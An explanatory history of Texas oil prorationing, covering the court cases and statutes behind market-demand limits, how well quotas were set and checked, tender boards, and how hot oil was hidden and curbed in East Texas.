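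The justices struck down one penalty in Oklahoma's statute, which let a court seize the wells of anyone who committed "waste", even if the person had broken no specific order. An operator could not tell from such a general word what was forbidden, and would have had to measure every well in the field to know the lawful share of a pool's output. The Oklahoma commission could do that measuring and tell each producer its share, and it kept its power to fine those who disobeyed its orders.

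The Texas limits remained illegal after *Champlin* because the state's own statute still forbade them. On 24 October 1932, in *People's Petroleum Producers, Inc. v. Smith*, a U.S. District Court again struck down the East Texas order because it limited production to market demand. According to *Stabilization* (Donoghue and Baker, 1933), a review for mining and petroleum engineers, that decision did much to bring about a new special legislative session.

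By then opinion in East Texas had turned in favor of limits. In June, 90 percent of the field's operators had signed a request for them, and 1,500 oilmen later met in Tyler to protest the October ruling. The state also had a financial reason to act, because over half its income came from petroleum taxes. Charles Terrell, the commission's chairman, warned legislators that if Texas did not decide how much oil the market needed, "someone in New York" would.

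The legislature passed the Market Demand Act on 12 November 1932, which solved the legal problem by redefining waste to include production "in excess of transportation or market facilities or reasonable market demand" (quoted in Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 1941). The commission no longer had to prove that surplus oil would leak or burn.

The official summary in the Texas Legislature's *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933* shows what legislators gave various groups in return. The commission could not restrict exploratory drilling, and it could not apply the market-demand rule to a new field until the field produced more than 10,000 barrels a day. The law exempted marginal wells, which were too weak to keep operating under a quota. The commission had to hold hearings, avoid discriminating between fields and protect consumers' interests. It could also require sworn statements about demand, which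 helped it justify its figures. When some producers asked for limits again in 2020, the law firm Sidley (2020) found that the market-demand power and the 10,000-barrel threshold were still in the Texas code.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the *MacMillan* ruling in a brief unsigned decision at the end of 1932, but the legislature had already changed the law on which the ruling was based.

### The federal ban on hot oil

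Texas could now punish a producer for exceeding a limit, but its power stopped at the state border. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, so an operator who got illegal oil into another state had largely escaped. Congress tried to close this gap in June 1933 with section 9(c) of the National Industrial Recovery Act, part of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The section authorised the president to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits, and Roosevelt imposed the ban in July.

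In January 1935 the Supreme Court struck down section 9(c) by eight votes to one. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935) rests on the principle that Congress must make the law itself, though it may leave the details to the president or tell him to act if he finds that certain facts exist. In section 9(c), Congress had not decided whether hot oil should be banned, given the president a standard for deciding, or required him to find any facts first. He could impose the ban or not, as he pleased, and people could go to prison for breaking it.

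The case also exposed carelessness. The oil companies had challenged a paragraph of a federal code that made it an offence to exceed a state quota, but an executive order had deleted that paragraph in September 1933, before they sued. The companies, the prosecutors and the lower courts were all unaware of the deletion, and the government did not restore the paragraph for a year. The United States then had no official gazette for publishing such orders. Congress created one, the Federal Register, later in 1935.

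The justices had assumed, without deciding, that Congress could ban the shipments if it did so properly. Congress responded about six weeks later with the Connally Hot Oil Act of 22 February 1935, named after Senator Tom Connally of Texas. The act banned the interstate shipment of "contraband oil", defined as oil produced, transported or withdrawn from storage in excess of what state law allowed. Violators faced a fine of up to $2,000, up to six months in prison, or both, and the government could confiscate the oil.

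Section 9(c) had left the president to decide whether to impose a ban. The Connally Act imposed the ban itself and required him to suspend it if he found that too little oil was moving between states to meet demand. This gave consumers some protection, at least on paper, against states that set their limits too low. The states still chose the limits. Federal officials did not set quotas for Texas or for any well, but they could prosecute people who shipped oil in breach of the quotas Texas had set. In a state without limits, the Act had nothing to enforce. Congress first passed the Act for a little over two years and made it permanent in 1942.

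### Who decides whether a quota is fair?

Once Texas could limit production to market demand, operators sued over how it divided the total. The Rowan & Nichols Oil Company objected to an East Texas order that limited each well's daily output to 2.32 percent of what it could produce in an hour, so a well capable of 1,000 barrels an hour could produce about 23 barrels a day. But the commission let marginal wells produce up to 20 barrels a day, so some of the best wells in the field got little more than some of the worst. The company argued that this let its neighbours drain oil from under its land and so deprived it of property without due process.

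The lower federal courts agreed with the company, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (1940). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that experts disagreed about how to measure each owner's fair share, and that a federal judge should not replace the commission's answer even if another seemed better. Three justices dissented because they thought the order gave one owner's oil to another. When the company challenged a replacement order, the U.S. Supreme Court (1941) again sided with the commission, holding that due process did not require judges to replace the commission's judgment with their own views based on conflicting expert testimony.

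In *MacMillan*, by contrast, the judges had studied how the commission arrived at its figure and rejected it for lack of tests. The commission had since gained a clear statute and a much larger staff, but the justices had also become far more willing to defer to regulators. The result made the limits stable, but it also meant that an operator with a good complaint about the formula would have to take it to the commission or the state's voters, because federal judges would rarely help.

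### Why a state could do what companies could not

The oil industry had its own plan to cut production, but in 1929 the Attorney General declined to shield the plan from antitrust law. In two later cases, one about gasoline and one about raisins, the Supreme Court explained the difference between lawful and unlawful limits.

*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) concerned a buying programme that large oil companies ran in the Midwest in 1935 and 1936. Small refiners there, some of them supplied with hot oil, were selling surplus gasoline cheaply because they had nowhere to store it. Each large company bought the surplus of one or more of these refiners, known as its "dancing partners", to keep the gasoline from lowering the market price. The government prosecuted the large companies under the Sherman Act, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five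 individuals.

The companies argued that they had only removed a destructive surplus, and that federal officials had known of the programme and encouraged it. Justice William Douglas answered that an agreement to raise or stabilise prices is illegal in itself, no matter how reasonable the prices are or how bad the conditions it is meant to cure. The officials' approval made no difference, because only Congress could exempt the companies, and the companies had not obtained approval in the way it required.

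*Parker v. Brown* (1943) concerned a Californian programme to support the price of raisins. Growers had to hand over 70 percent of their 1940 crop to pools under official control and could sell only the remaining 30 percent freely. California grew nearly all the country's raisins and sent most of them to other states, so the programme affected prices nationwide. Porter Brown, a grower and packer, sued to stop it.

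The justices assumed that the same scheme would have been illegal if the growers had agreed on it among themselves, but they upheld it unanimously because the state had imposed it. Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private businesses, they reasoned, and had given no sign that it meant to stop a state from regulating its own economy. This exemption is called state-action immunity. Growers had proposed the raisin programme and voted for it, but a state commission had held hearings and adopted it, and the state enforced it.

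The two schemes may have much the same effect on a buyer of raisins or gasoline, but they differ in who makes the decision and who can be held responsible for it. Chief Justice Harlan Stone added in *Parker* that a state cannot simply authorise private companies to break the Sherman Act. MacMillan's lawyers had made a similar point in 1931. They argued that the Texas limits were a plan that oil companies and the commission had worked out together without the legislature's authority, rather than commands of the state.

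The modern test for antitrust immunity comes from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). Private parties who restrict competition under a state scheme are immune only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of allowing the restriction and actively supervises what they do. In *Midcal*, California required wine merchants to follow prices that wine producers had set. The policy was clear enough, but the scheme failed the test because no official reviewed those prices.

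The Supreme Court spelled out what supervision means in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Practising dentists controlled the board, which had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The justices held that such a board needs supervision even though it is formally part of the state. The supervisor must not be active in the same market, and must examine the substance of a decision as well as the procedure. It must also have the power to veto or change the decision, though having that power without using it is not enough.

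The Market Demand Act would easily meet the requirement of a clear policy. The Railroad Commission's own orders would probably not need a separate supervisor, since its elected members did not represent oil companies. The help it took from the industry would raise harder questions. In Oklahoma, committees of producers helped administer the quotas, and producers paid the salary of the umpire who checked them. The justices accepted this in *Champlin* because the committees and umpires only gathered facts and the state commission made the decisions. If the commission had approved the producers' figures without examining them, the producers would have little claim to immunity today.

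## How were quotas set and checked?

The Market Demand Act of 1932 let the Railroad Commission limit Texas oil output to what buyers would take. The commission still had to set a monthly quota for each well and check whether operators kept to it. Both tasks became harder as the number of wells grew.

### From national demand to a single well

The US Bureau of Mines first estimated how much oil the country would need and recommended a share for each of the main producing states. Such federal figures were close to orders under an industry code that ran from September 1933 to May 1935. The Interior Department certified a share to Texas, and the commission set the state's market demand to match. Federal lawyers described the arrangement this way in the trial record of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Panama Refining Company et al. vs. A. D. Ryan* (1934). The company that brought the case complained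 that the commission was simply following instructions from Harold Ickes, the interior secretary.

After the Supreme Court struck down the code, the figures were only advice. Ickes testified in 1937 that the states generally followed them but did not feel bound by them, according to the Senate Committee on Finance's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937). Ernest Thompson, the commissioner who dominated the Texas agency, told the same hearing that the bureau had not caught up with rising demand.

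Pipeline companies and refiners also told the commission how much oil they wanted to take in the coming month, in requests called nominations. The commission set gas quotas in a similar way until 1992, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Big U.S. Gas Producing States Fan Prorationing Controversy* (1992). Nominations were the most direct evidence of demand, but they gave the large companies that bought most of the oil some influence over the total.

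The commissioners set the statewide figure after a public hearing. They had some latitude, because in 1941 a Texas appeals court defined reasonable market demand as the oil needed for current consumption plus "a reasonable amount of oil for storage and working stocks" (quoted by Sidley). Kansas, Louisiana, New Mexico and Oklahoma held similar hearings, and together with Texas they produced 73 percent of the country's oil in 1937.

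The commission then divided the state total among fields. By law it could not unreasonably favour one field over another, and the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas held that it had to work out the demand for each field's oil before assigning shares. In the East Texas field, however, the commission set the total by reservoir pressure, although buyers might have taken much more. Its engineers lowered a gauge down selected wells on piano wire and compared the readings with the field's output. They concluded that the pressure would stay roughly constant if the field produced 425,000 to 450,000 barrels a day, because water would then move in about as fast as the oil came out.

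The last step was the well itself. Its allowable was its maximum rate multiplied by a percentage that the commission set for everyone:

allowable = maximum rate × permitted percentage

In East Texas the maximum rate was the well's "hourly potential", the amount it could produce in an hour with the valves open. Engineers usually measured a full day's flow, but Thompson said this would have made East Texas look inconsistent with every other field in the state. The commission tested only key wells and drew contour lines on a map to estimate what the wells around them could produce. In October 1933 each well was allowed to produce 5.75% of its hourly potential per day, so a well with a potential of 1,000 barrels an hour was allowed 57.5 barrels a day. By early 1937 the percentage was 2.32%, and the same well was allowed 23.2 barrels a day.

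Elsewhere, regulators in the mature system took a well's maximum rate from a table instead of a test. Arnold, who planned crude supplies for a major oil company in the 1960s, explains in *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities* that a well's depth then determined its full allowable. He describes depth as a stand-in for the operator's costs. A table is easy to check because a well's depth is harder to exaggerate than its flow. The New Mexico Oil Conservation Division still has rules of this kind, which multiply an allowable for each depth range by a market-demand percentage.

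Texans stated allowables in producing days, which were another way of expressing the percentage. For May 1956, the Railroad Commission of Texas (1956) allowed several fields 15 days, Shafter Lake (Yates) 13 days and Block 12 only 7. A well with a maximum rate of 100 barrels a day could produce 3,100 barrels that month if it flowed every day. At 15 days, its allowable would be 1,500 barrels, or 48 percent of that maximum. At 7 days, it would be 700 barrels. The commission could cut the output of thousands of wells by changing one number, without recalculating each one.

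### The 1931 order and the reward for drilling

The commission tried a much cruder rule before it arrived at these formulas. The order that reopened East Texas in September 1931 limited every well to 225 barrels a day and the whole field to 400,000. TIME's *East Texas Prorated* put the number of wells at about 1,800, which gives a combined limit of 405,000 barrels, close to the field total. As the Texas State Library and Archives Commission points out, the order took no account of how much land a well drained or how much it could produce. Its advantage was speed, because officials needed only to count the wells.

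When every well gets the same quota, an owner gets a larger share by drilling another well. Suppose two owners, Evans and Ford, have equal amounts of land over a field limited to 1,000 barrels a day, and the regulator divides that total equally among the wells.

| | Quota per well | Evans | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has two wells | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| Evans drills two more | 167 | 667 | 333 |
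| Ford drills two more | 125 | 500 | 500 |

Evans gains 167 barrels a day and Ford loses the same amount, which Ford can recover only by drilling too. Once Ford does, the two have spent $104,000 on four wells, at the East Texas cost of $26,000 each, and neither sells more oil than before.

The reward for drilling a new well was large at first. Crude rose to 85 cents a barrel soon after the order, so a new well producing 225 barrels a day earned the operator about $167 a day after the landowner's one-eighth share, enough to repay the cost of drilling in about five months. The authorities soon cut the quota per well to try to keep total output down, but an operator who stopped drilling would have taken the same cuts without getting any of the new quotas.

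From late 1932 the commission based quotas on each well's potential, which treated strong wells more fairly but still rewarded drilling, because each new well got its own quota. The field had 9,300 wells in December 1932, more than 11,000 a year later and 22,000 or 23,000 by February 1937 (Ickes and Thompson gave different figures), or about one well for every six acres. Between late 1933 and early 1937 the quota for a well with a given potential fell by 60 percent, while the field's total fell only from about 550,000 barrels a day in June 1933 to 450,000. Most of the difference must have gone to new wells and to a minimum quota for weak ones. By 1936, a well with a potential of 1,000 barrels an hour would have taken about three years to repay its cost, even before running expenses.

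The commission could have removed the incentive to drill extra wells by dividing the total according to acreage alone. An owner with 40 acres would then get the same quota with one well or ten, and would drill only the wells needed to produce it. But an owner with half an acre would get almost nothing.

### Small tracts and weak wells

The commission had required a minimum distance between wells since 1919, so it could have stopped much of this drilling, but it granted many exceptions to both the spacing rule and the output limits. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* says that Thompson and the other commissioners did this to win over small producers. It calls the policy politically successful but economically wasteful, because the commission approved thousands of wells that produced very little.

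The small producers' votes were one reason for the policy. Thompson testified that oil regulation had been a vital issue in his last election, and that 141 of the state's 254 counties produced oil. He also said he thought of the state's six million consumers before its 11,000 producers, but producers had far more at stake in a spacing permit.

Spacing rules also raised a problem of fairness. A strict rule would have left many small tracts without a well, and under the rule of capture their owners would have lost their oil to the neighbours. Exceptions let these owners drill, but a formula that allocated production per well could then give a small owner far more oil than the tract had ever held.

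A common compromise was the "50-50" formula, which divided half of a field's total equally among its wells and the other half by acreage. *Railroad Commission v. Humble Oil & Refining Co* (McClendon, 1946), a Texas appeals court ruling, explains how the commission applied this formula to the Hawkins field in 1944. Suppose a field may produce 1,000 barrels a day from ten wells, nine on 40 acres each and one on a single acre. Each well gets 50 barrels from the equal half. The acreage half adds about 55 barrels for each 40-acre well and 1.4 for the one-acre well. The small tract therefore gets about 51 barrels an acre each day, while the large ones get fewer than 3.

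Large leaseholders fought such formulas for decades. Culver writes in *Railroad Commission v. Aluminum Co. of America* that those in the Appling field objected to "enormous drainage" to wells on town lots and other small tracts. The most extreme example was the Normanna gas field, where the commission divided a third of the field's total quota equally among the wells. In *Atlantic Refining Co. v. Railroad Com'n of Texas*, an expert witness estimated that one 0.3-acre tract had $7,000 worth of gas beneath it and that its well would produce about $2.5 million worth over twenty years. The Texas Supreme Court struck down the formula in March 1961, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas's own history.

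By 1963 the commission was dividing one oil field's allowed production among tracts without counting the wells on them. It allocated half by acreage and half by the volume of oil-bearing rock under each tract, according to *Pickens v. Railroad Commission*. Such a formula rewards owners for having oil underground rather than for drilling wells, but it came some thirty years after the East Texas boom.

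Marginal wells had their own protection. Ickes argued on conservation grounds for keeping them going, because the country needed the oil that only they could reach.

In East Texas this protection for marginal wells, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1940, left most wells with close to a flat quota, much like the 1931 quota that the formula based on potential had replaced. Marginal wells could produce up to 20 barrels a day, and Thompson said that even the best wells got only about 30. The formula's 2.32 percent of hourly potential came to more than 20 barrels only for wells with a potential above 862 barrels an hour, and on Thompson's figures the average well's potential was about 565. If the field produced 450,000 barrels a day from 23,000 wells, the average well produced just under 20.

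### Checking wells one at a time

At first the commission tried to check every well, but Thompson said this became impossible once the field had five or six thousand wells. In 1932 operators met some inspectors with shotguns, and it later emerged that many inspectors had taken bribes to ignore violations. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission describes the field staff at the end of that year as still "underqualified and subject to intimidation".

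Thompson responded by hiring new graduates in geology and petroleum engineering. He knew most would leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, but expected them to keep supporting the commission after they left. This improved the agency's competence, but it also meant many of its inspectors could expect to work one day for the companies they were inspecting.

Federal agents joined the work in 1933, and their physical inspections could be intrusive. According to statements in the U.S. Supreme Court record, they went onto the Panama Refining Company's property over its objections and measured the oil in its tanks, once returning at night. In September 1933 they dug up a pipe at a well belonging to the company's president, A. F. Anding, and cut it with a blowtorch. Their chief, Archie Ryan, told Anding that he could disconnect any pipe he believed was a by-pass, a hidden line that took oil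 around the measuring tanks. One former agent said he had gauged tanks only at independent refineries and pipelines. The government said it concentrated on refineries because they were the main outlet for illegal oil, but the independents could reasonably have seen this as harassment.

Such visits could find a hidden pipe that no document would reveal, but they could not cover the whole field. In 1937 the federal office had 60 people outside Washington. Even if all of them had worked only in East Texas, there would have been about 370 wells for each person, and they had other fields to watch too.

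### Following one barrel through the records

Records covered much more oil, because several parties handled every barrel. A barrel's records started with the test used to set its well's allowable. The oil flowed from the well into a tank on the producer's land, where someone gauged it by measuring its depth. It then entered the buyer's pipeline and became the buyer's property, as the Amazon Petroleum Corporation's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* describes. The gauge reading therefore determined how much the buyer owed, which gave both sides a commercial reason to measure honestly.

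The producer had to report the month's output under oath. Sometimes the report alone revealed a breach, even one of less than three barrels a day. On 23 October 1933 Ryan wrote to the Ortiz Oil Company that its September report showed 73 barrels more than Texas allowed, and asked for a sworn explanation.

A dishonest producer would have left out the 73 barrels, so officials also needed figures from someone else. Suppose a lease is allowed to produce 900 barrels in a month, and its tank holds 200 barrels at the start and 250 at the end. The producer reports an output of 900 barrels and sales of 850, which matches the 50-barrel rise in the tank. But the pipeline company reports that it received 1,150 barrels from the lease. Adding the 50 barrels that stayed in the tank, the wells must have produced 1,200, which is 300 over the limit.

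The producer might persuade the pipeline company to report 850 as well. But the company would then deliver 300 barrels more than it had reported receiving. To avoid detection, the refinery that bought them and anyone else who handled the oil would have to hide the excess too. Refineries had to report where they got their oil, what they did with it and where they sent it. They also had to open their books to inspection, so an agent could compare the quantities with the payments.

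The principle is still in use. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Monthly Report and Operations Statement for Refineries* (2026) shows that the Galveston Bay refinery began May 2026 with 2,723,909 barrels of motor gasoline. It received 2,229 barrels, made 9,494,033, put 15,362 back into its own processes and delivered 10,333,827. That should have left 1,870,982 barrels at the end of the month, and the refinery reported 1,870,983.

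Comparing reports from wells, pipelines and refineries is weakest as a check when the same people own all three, because matching reports then provide little more evidence than one. The government's lawyers complained that refineries in East Texas often had pipes running directly to wells, and that operators kept changing company names and transferring titles.

### Tenders and the Federal Tender Board

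Reports arrived after the oil had moved, and by then it might already have been burned. The commission therefore banned moving oil in Texas without a tender showing which well it came from and on which day. It kept an account for each source and deducted each shipment from it. Once the account was empty, the owner could not lawfully ship any more.

Within days, Thompson recalled, the railways' lawyers objected. The commission would fine a railway $1,000 a day for carrying oil without a tender, but federal regulators could fine it $1,000 for refusing a shipment. Thompson said this conflict was why Texas asked Washington for help. The Connally Act, which Congress passed in 1935, protected carriers that refused suspicious oil or oil without a required certificate. It also protected carriers and buyers who had relied in good faith on a certificate that looked valid, so honest firms had good reason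 to insist on one.

According to Ickes, the government had already tried federal certificates in East Texas through a tender board it set up in October 1934. The Supreme Court removed that board's legal basis the following January. On 1 March 1935, President Roosevelt used the new Act to establish Federal Tender Board No. 1, with three members and authority over four counties and part of a fifth. Its chairman, Norman Meyers, had written the 1933 law article on oil limits with J. Howard Marshall. That April, an order by Roosevelt (1935) added an agency to investigate applications.

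An operator who wanted to send oil out of the state applied to the board at Kilgore. Staff had 24 hours to check the application against the records and pass it to the board. The board had to offer the applicant a hearing before refusing, and the applicant could appeal a refusal to a federal court. Captains of ships carrying oil from Texas or Louisiana ports also had to file reports, which made it harder to smuggle oil out by sea.

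Ickes gave the figures for the most recent fiscal year, presumably the twelve months to June 1936:

| | Applications | Barrels |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5,968 | 222,034,000 |
| Not approved | 197 | 2,212,000 |
| Still pending | 42 | 532,000 |
| **Total** | **6,207** | **224,778,000** |

This check cost about a tenth of a cent per barrel, when East Texas crude sold for more than a dollar. No other check covered so much oil for so little effort. Inspectors would have had to make eight million visits to watch 22,000 wells every day for a year, whereas the board made about 6,200 decisions. The board needed so few because the oil from thousands of wells left the field through far fewer pipelines, refineries and railway loading points. According to the government's lawyers, 82 percent of the field's output eventually left Texas, so the federal certificate covered most of it.

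The total is well above the roughly 165 million barrels that the field would have produced at 450,000 a day, probably because it includes refined products and some oil that moved more than once. The low refusal rate doesn't show that only 1 percent of East Texas oil was illegal. Ickes attributed the low rate to applicants knowing that the board would check, and said it didn't indicate how much illegal oil would move if the controls were relaxed. Certificates were also not enough on their own, since the board could recognise excess oil only because the commission had given every well a quota and collected reports on its output.

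East Texas was the only field that needed a tender board in the 1930s. Elsewhere, officials examined reports and made regular inspections. The board later opened offices in other parts of Texas and in Louisiana, and a successor was still enforcing the Connally Act in 1963, according to the National Archives at Fort Worth's *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*.

### Penalties

In the same fiscal year, federal prosecutors began 98 criminal cases under the Connally Act. Sixty-one ended in guilty pleas and fines, 18 were dismissed, and 19 were awaiting trial. The maximum fine of $2,000 equaled the value of about 1,700 barrels of East Texas crude in 1936. Some storage tanks in the field held 55,000 barrels or more, so a fine alone might have been a tolerable business expense.

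Seizure was a more serious threat because the loss grew with the amount of illegal oil. Texas could sue the oil itself, which helped in a field where ownership was hard to trace. It could then sell the oil at the courthouse door to the highest bidder. One batch of 156,000 barrels brought the state $156,000. Thompson said in 1937 that the commission had another two or three million barrels sealed in tanks, which the owners could not sell or move. Federal courts could return confiscated oil if losing it would cause undue hardship.

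The commission had a simpler remedy for wells that exceeded their quotas. It deducted the excess from their future production. In late 1959, M. B. Rudman and his partners produced $76,000 worth of gas above the limits on six wells. The commission ordered the wells shut until they had made up the difference, according to Hughes (1961), in *Railroad Commission v. Rudman*.

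## How was hot oil produced and sold, and what reduced it?

A regulator can deduct excess oil from a well's future quota only if someone has measured the excess. In East Texas in the early 1930s, operators hid the excess at every stage from the well to the filling station.

Some operators faked wells to get extra quotas. *The History of the East Texas Oil Field* (Silvey, 2009), a thesis completed in 1938, describes an operator who made one well serve as three. The operator moved a drilling rig to a new spot and ran the boilers and machinery for as long as drilling a real well would have taken, but sank only about a hundred feet of pipe. The operator then fitted valves and told the Railroad Commission that the well was complete. An underground line from the real well fed the fake one, so the oil appeared to fall within a lawful quota. The trick saved $15,000 to $20,000 in drilling costs.

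Others needed only a by-pass around the measuring tanks. Investigators found that one refinery had by-passes to at least four leases. One of these, to a lease allowed to produce 61.5 barrels a day, was in place for only three or four days, so an inspector could easily have missed it.

Oil in a large tank was harder to hide, but its owners could delay anyone who came to measure it. At one refinery, the owners turned commission employees away from a 55,000-barrel tank. By the time the employees returned the next day with legal authority to enter, the owners had cut down the steel stairway to the top. This gave the owners ample time to pump out the oil before anyone found another way up.

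The main buyers of hot oil were small refineries called topping or skimming plants, which made low-grade gasoline. By early 1934 the field had sixty refineries of all sizes, and only four filed the reports that the commission required. According to state investigators, the wells that supplied the sixty refineries could lawfully produce 18,000 barrels a day, but the products leaving by rail must have taken about 60,000 barrels of crude a day to make. About 70 percent of the crude therefore had no apparent lawful source.

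Refining also disguised hot oil, because the gasoline made from it was indistinguishable from any other. Fleets of trucks carried the gasoline to towns several hundred miles away, and according to Silvey, the state gasoline tax was paid on hardly any of it. Railway tank cars also carried it to the Middle West.

### Why evasion paid

Hot oil sold at a discount. In January 1933 a company official told an Oklahoma senate committee that the company had bought at least 525,000 barrels at 24 to 40 percent below the posted price. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, Interior Secretary Ickes suspected that oil companies were calling for production limits while buying hot oil cheaply.

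Suppose an East Texas operator in 1935 produced 100 barrels a day over the legal limit for 30 days and sold the 3,000 extra barrels at 60 cents each, when the posted price was $1. After paying the landowner's one-eighth share, the operator would keep $1,575. Nearly all of that would be profit, because a well that flows by itself costs very little to run.

The Connally Act's maximum fine was $2,000, but a list of cases that the Justice Department gave the Senate Committee on Finance shows that judges in Tyler mostly imposed fines of $100 to $300 and suspended the jail terms. The list doesn't record how much oil each person had moved, so some of them may have been minor offenders. An operator who cared only about the average outcome would have faced these odds:

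| Penalty if caught | Evasion pays if the chance of being caught is |
|---|---|
| $150 fine, after selling the oil | Anything, even 100 percent |
| $2,000 fine, after selling the oil | Below 79 percent |
| $150 fine and loss of the oil | Below 91 percent |
| $2,000 fine and loss of the oil | Below 44 percent |

Even the harshest of these penalties would have deterred the operator only if the authorities caught nearly half of all offenders.

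Refiners also gained from hot oil. E. B. Swanson, a federal oil official, told the Senate committee that hot gasoline usually sold for half a cent to a cent a gallon less than lawful gasoline, and sometimes for even less. This was a large discount, since the normal refinery price was only about 5.4 cents a gallon. If a refiner got 20 gallons of gasoline from each barrel of crude, paying 60 cents for a hot barrel instead of $1 for a lawful one would let it charge a cent a gallon less and still come out 20 cents a barrel ahead. By Swanson's account, independent refiners who bought lawful crude were losing as much as 20 cents a barrel at the time.

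Dealers who bought hot gasoline cut their prices to win customers, and their competitors had to follow, so a fairly small quantity of hot gasoline could start a price war across several states.

### Producing freely under an injunction

Operators could also exceed their limits without hiding the oil, by challenging the limits in court. The commission's first order for East Texas, in April 1931, drew forty lawsuits, according to Silvey, and federal judges granted temporary injunctions against enforcing it. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that Charles Terrell, the commission's chairman, complained that such cases took "sometimes six months and often one to two years" to settle. Meanwhile, the operators who had sued could produce as much as they liked, so they could gain a great deal even if they eventually lost.

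An injunction in October 1931 would have let certain wells produce 5,000 barrels a day instead of 165, but the governor's troops held them to the lower limit. At 85 cents a barrel, the extra oil would have paid for a $26,000 well in about a week.

Injunctions also weakened the limits for everyone else. In 1931, the East Texas Chamber of Commerce said that operators without injunctions had gotten the commission's permission to produce in the same proportion as those who had them, which led others to defy the commission altogether.

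Thompson told the Senate committee that the commission had gone through 2,080 lawsuits before it could prove its case. From June 1933, he said, the commission could use its readings of the reservoir's pressure to defend its orders in federal court.

### How much hot oil was there?

People usually estimated hot oil by subtracting the lawful limit from a figure for the field's total output. Both numbers could be wrong. For example, the Chamber of Commerce claimed in a pamphlet that East Texas was producing 1.4 million barrels a day just before the shutdown of August 1931, but a petition in the same pamphlet gives 800,000, and Libecap and Wiggins give 738,035 for that month. Some estimates also counted oil that a court had allowed an operator to produce.

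The estimates below, all in barrels a day, come from several kinds of source, including a trade weekly (the Oil and Gas Journal) and a news report on the first federal tender board (TIME's *Boiling Oil*).

| Date | Lawful limit | Estimated excess | Who made the estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1931 | About 190,000 | About 310,000 | Calculated from Silvey | Includes oil produced under injunctions; other accounts give a lower limit |
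| June 1932 | 325,000 | 100,000 to 350,000 | Various, reported by Silvey | The highest guess is over three times the lowest |
| 25 March 1933 | 400,000 | 379,000 | Oil and Gas Journal | Operators had reported only 231,000 of it |
| 30 March 1933 | 400,000 | 600,000 | Oil and Gas Journal | A round figure, far above the one for five days earlier |
| May 1933 | About 850,000 | About 225,000 | Calculated from Libecap and Wiggins' peak output and Ickes's testimony | The limit is inferred from a later cut |
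| Early 1934 | 18,000 for the wells supplying sixty refineries | About 42,000 | State investigators, reported by Silvey | Covers only products that left by rail |
| Autumn 1934 | Not given | At least 100,000 | TIME | No method given |
| Year to June 1936 | About 450,000 | 6,000 that failed to get federal clearance | Calculated from Ickes's testimony | Covers only oil whose owners applied for a permit |

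Hot oil fell between March and May 1933 largely because the commission had more than doubled the lawful limit, which made much of it legal. Enforcement had little to do with the drop. The field's output rose, and by May, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, the price had fallen to 4 cents a barrel.

### Which measures worked?

Troops had the fastest effect, closing the whole field within about a day in August 1931. When production resumed, Governor Sterling's Special Order 48 allowed military courts to try people who exceeded the limits, though some operators still produced hot oil, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. In February 1932 a court stopped the soldiers from enforcing quotas, though the last of them stayed in the field until December. Operators returned to full production, and by June they were exceeding the limits by at least 100,000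 barrels a day. The soldiers' legal powers therefore seem to have mattered more than their presence, although the quality of the force had also declined because inexperienced men recruited from the unemployed had replaced the original soldiers.

Adding inspectors did little by itself to reduce hot oil. In 1931 the commission had half a dozen umpires and a few assistants in a field that was gaining 500 wells a month. A large federal force arrived in September 1933, but Silvey found no apparent change for some months. The agents were inexperienced, and an injunction barred them from the refineries and records of the companies that had sued in the *Panama Refining* case.

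Hot oil seems to have declined between early 1933 and early 1934, though the estimates are hard to compare. The July 1933 federal ban on interstate shipments and the commission's new pressure readings may have helped. But the price of crude rose to $1 a barrel by the end of September, which worked against both measures by making hot oil worth more.

In March 1934 Texas enacted a law requiring refineries to report where their oil came from. Independent refiners had fought the bill, bringing a special train of opponents to the capital to argue that it would put people out of work. The law did not end the hot oil trade. Swanson's office received hundreds of complaints about price wars in the Middle West that summer, and in the autumn TIME was still reporting at least 100,000 barrels of hot oil a day, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the 42,000 from early 1934. Silvey gives more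 credit to a federal tax on crude oil, which let agents inspect producers' and refiners' books, but she cites no figures.

Federal officials also tried to have companies buy up the surplus. In July and August 1934, companies bought gasoline in East Texas under contracts that officials had approved. Many of the contracts were with refiners who promised to use only lawful oil. Other plants kept making gasoline from hot oil, and people in the industry called the scheme an attempt to "buy the ocean". If the purchases had raised the price of gasoline, they would also have made hot oil more profitable.

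The first federal tender board began work on 23 October 1934. Swanson said complaints about price wars then dwindled and stopped, but Ickes told the same committee that there was some improvement but nothing "definite or sustained" until the Connally Act.

The Supreme Court's ruling of 7 January 1935 then left the field without a federal board until 1 March. If the tenders had been responsible for the improvement, hot oil should have increased during those 53 days. Charles Francis, a lawyer who had handled the federal government's cases in the field, testified that thousands of barrels were pouring into other states just before the new law took effect, but gave no more exact figure. Retail gasoline prices show no sign of such an increase. Before tax, the average price in 50 cities rose from 11.92 cents a gallon on 1 November to 12.90 on 1 January and 13.22 on 1 March. But filling stations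 may have been slow to change their prices, and Texas still had its own tender board.

The evidence for the period after March 1935 is stronger. Ickes said that wholesale gasoline prices rose at once, and independent refiners' own figures showed losses turning into profits of 1 to 15 cents a barrel. In February 1937, Thompson said that hot oil had "just about disappeared". These men all wanted Congress to make the Connally Act permanent, so they had reason to praise it. Demand was also growing. American crude production rose by 30 percent between September 1934 and February 1937, and Swanson acknowledged that gasoline demand had increased in the spring of 1935. Some of the price recovery would probably have happened without the Act.

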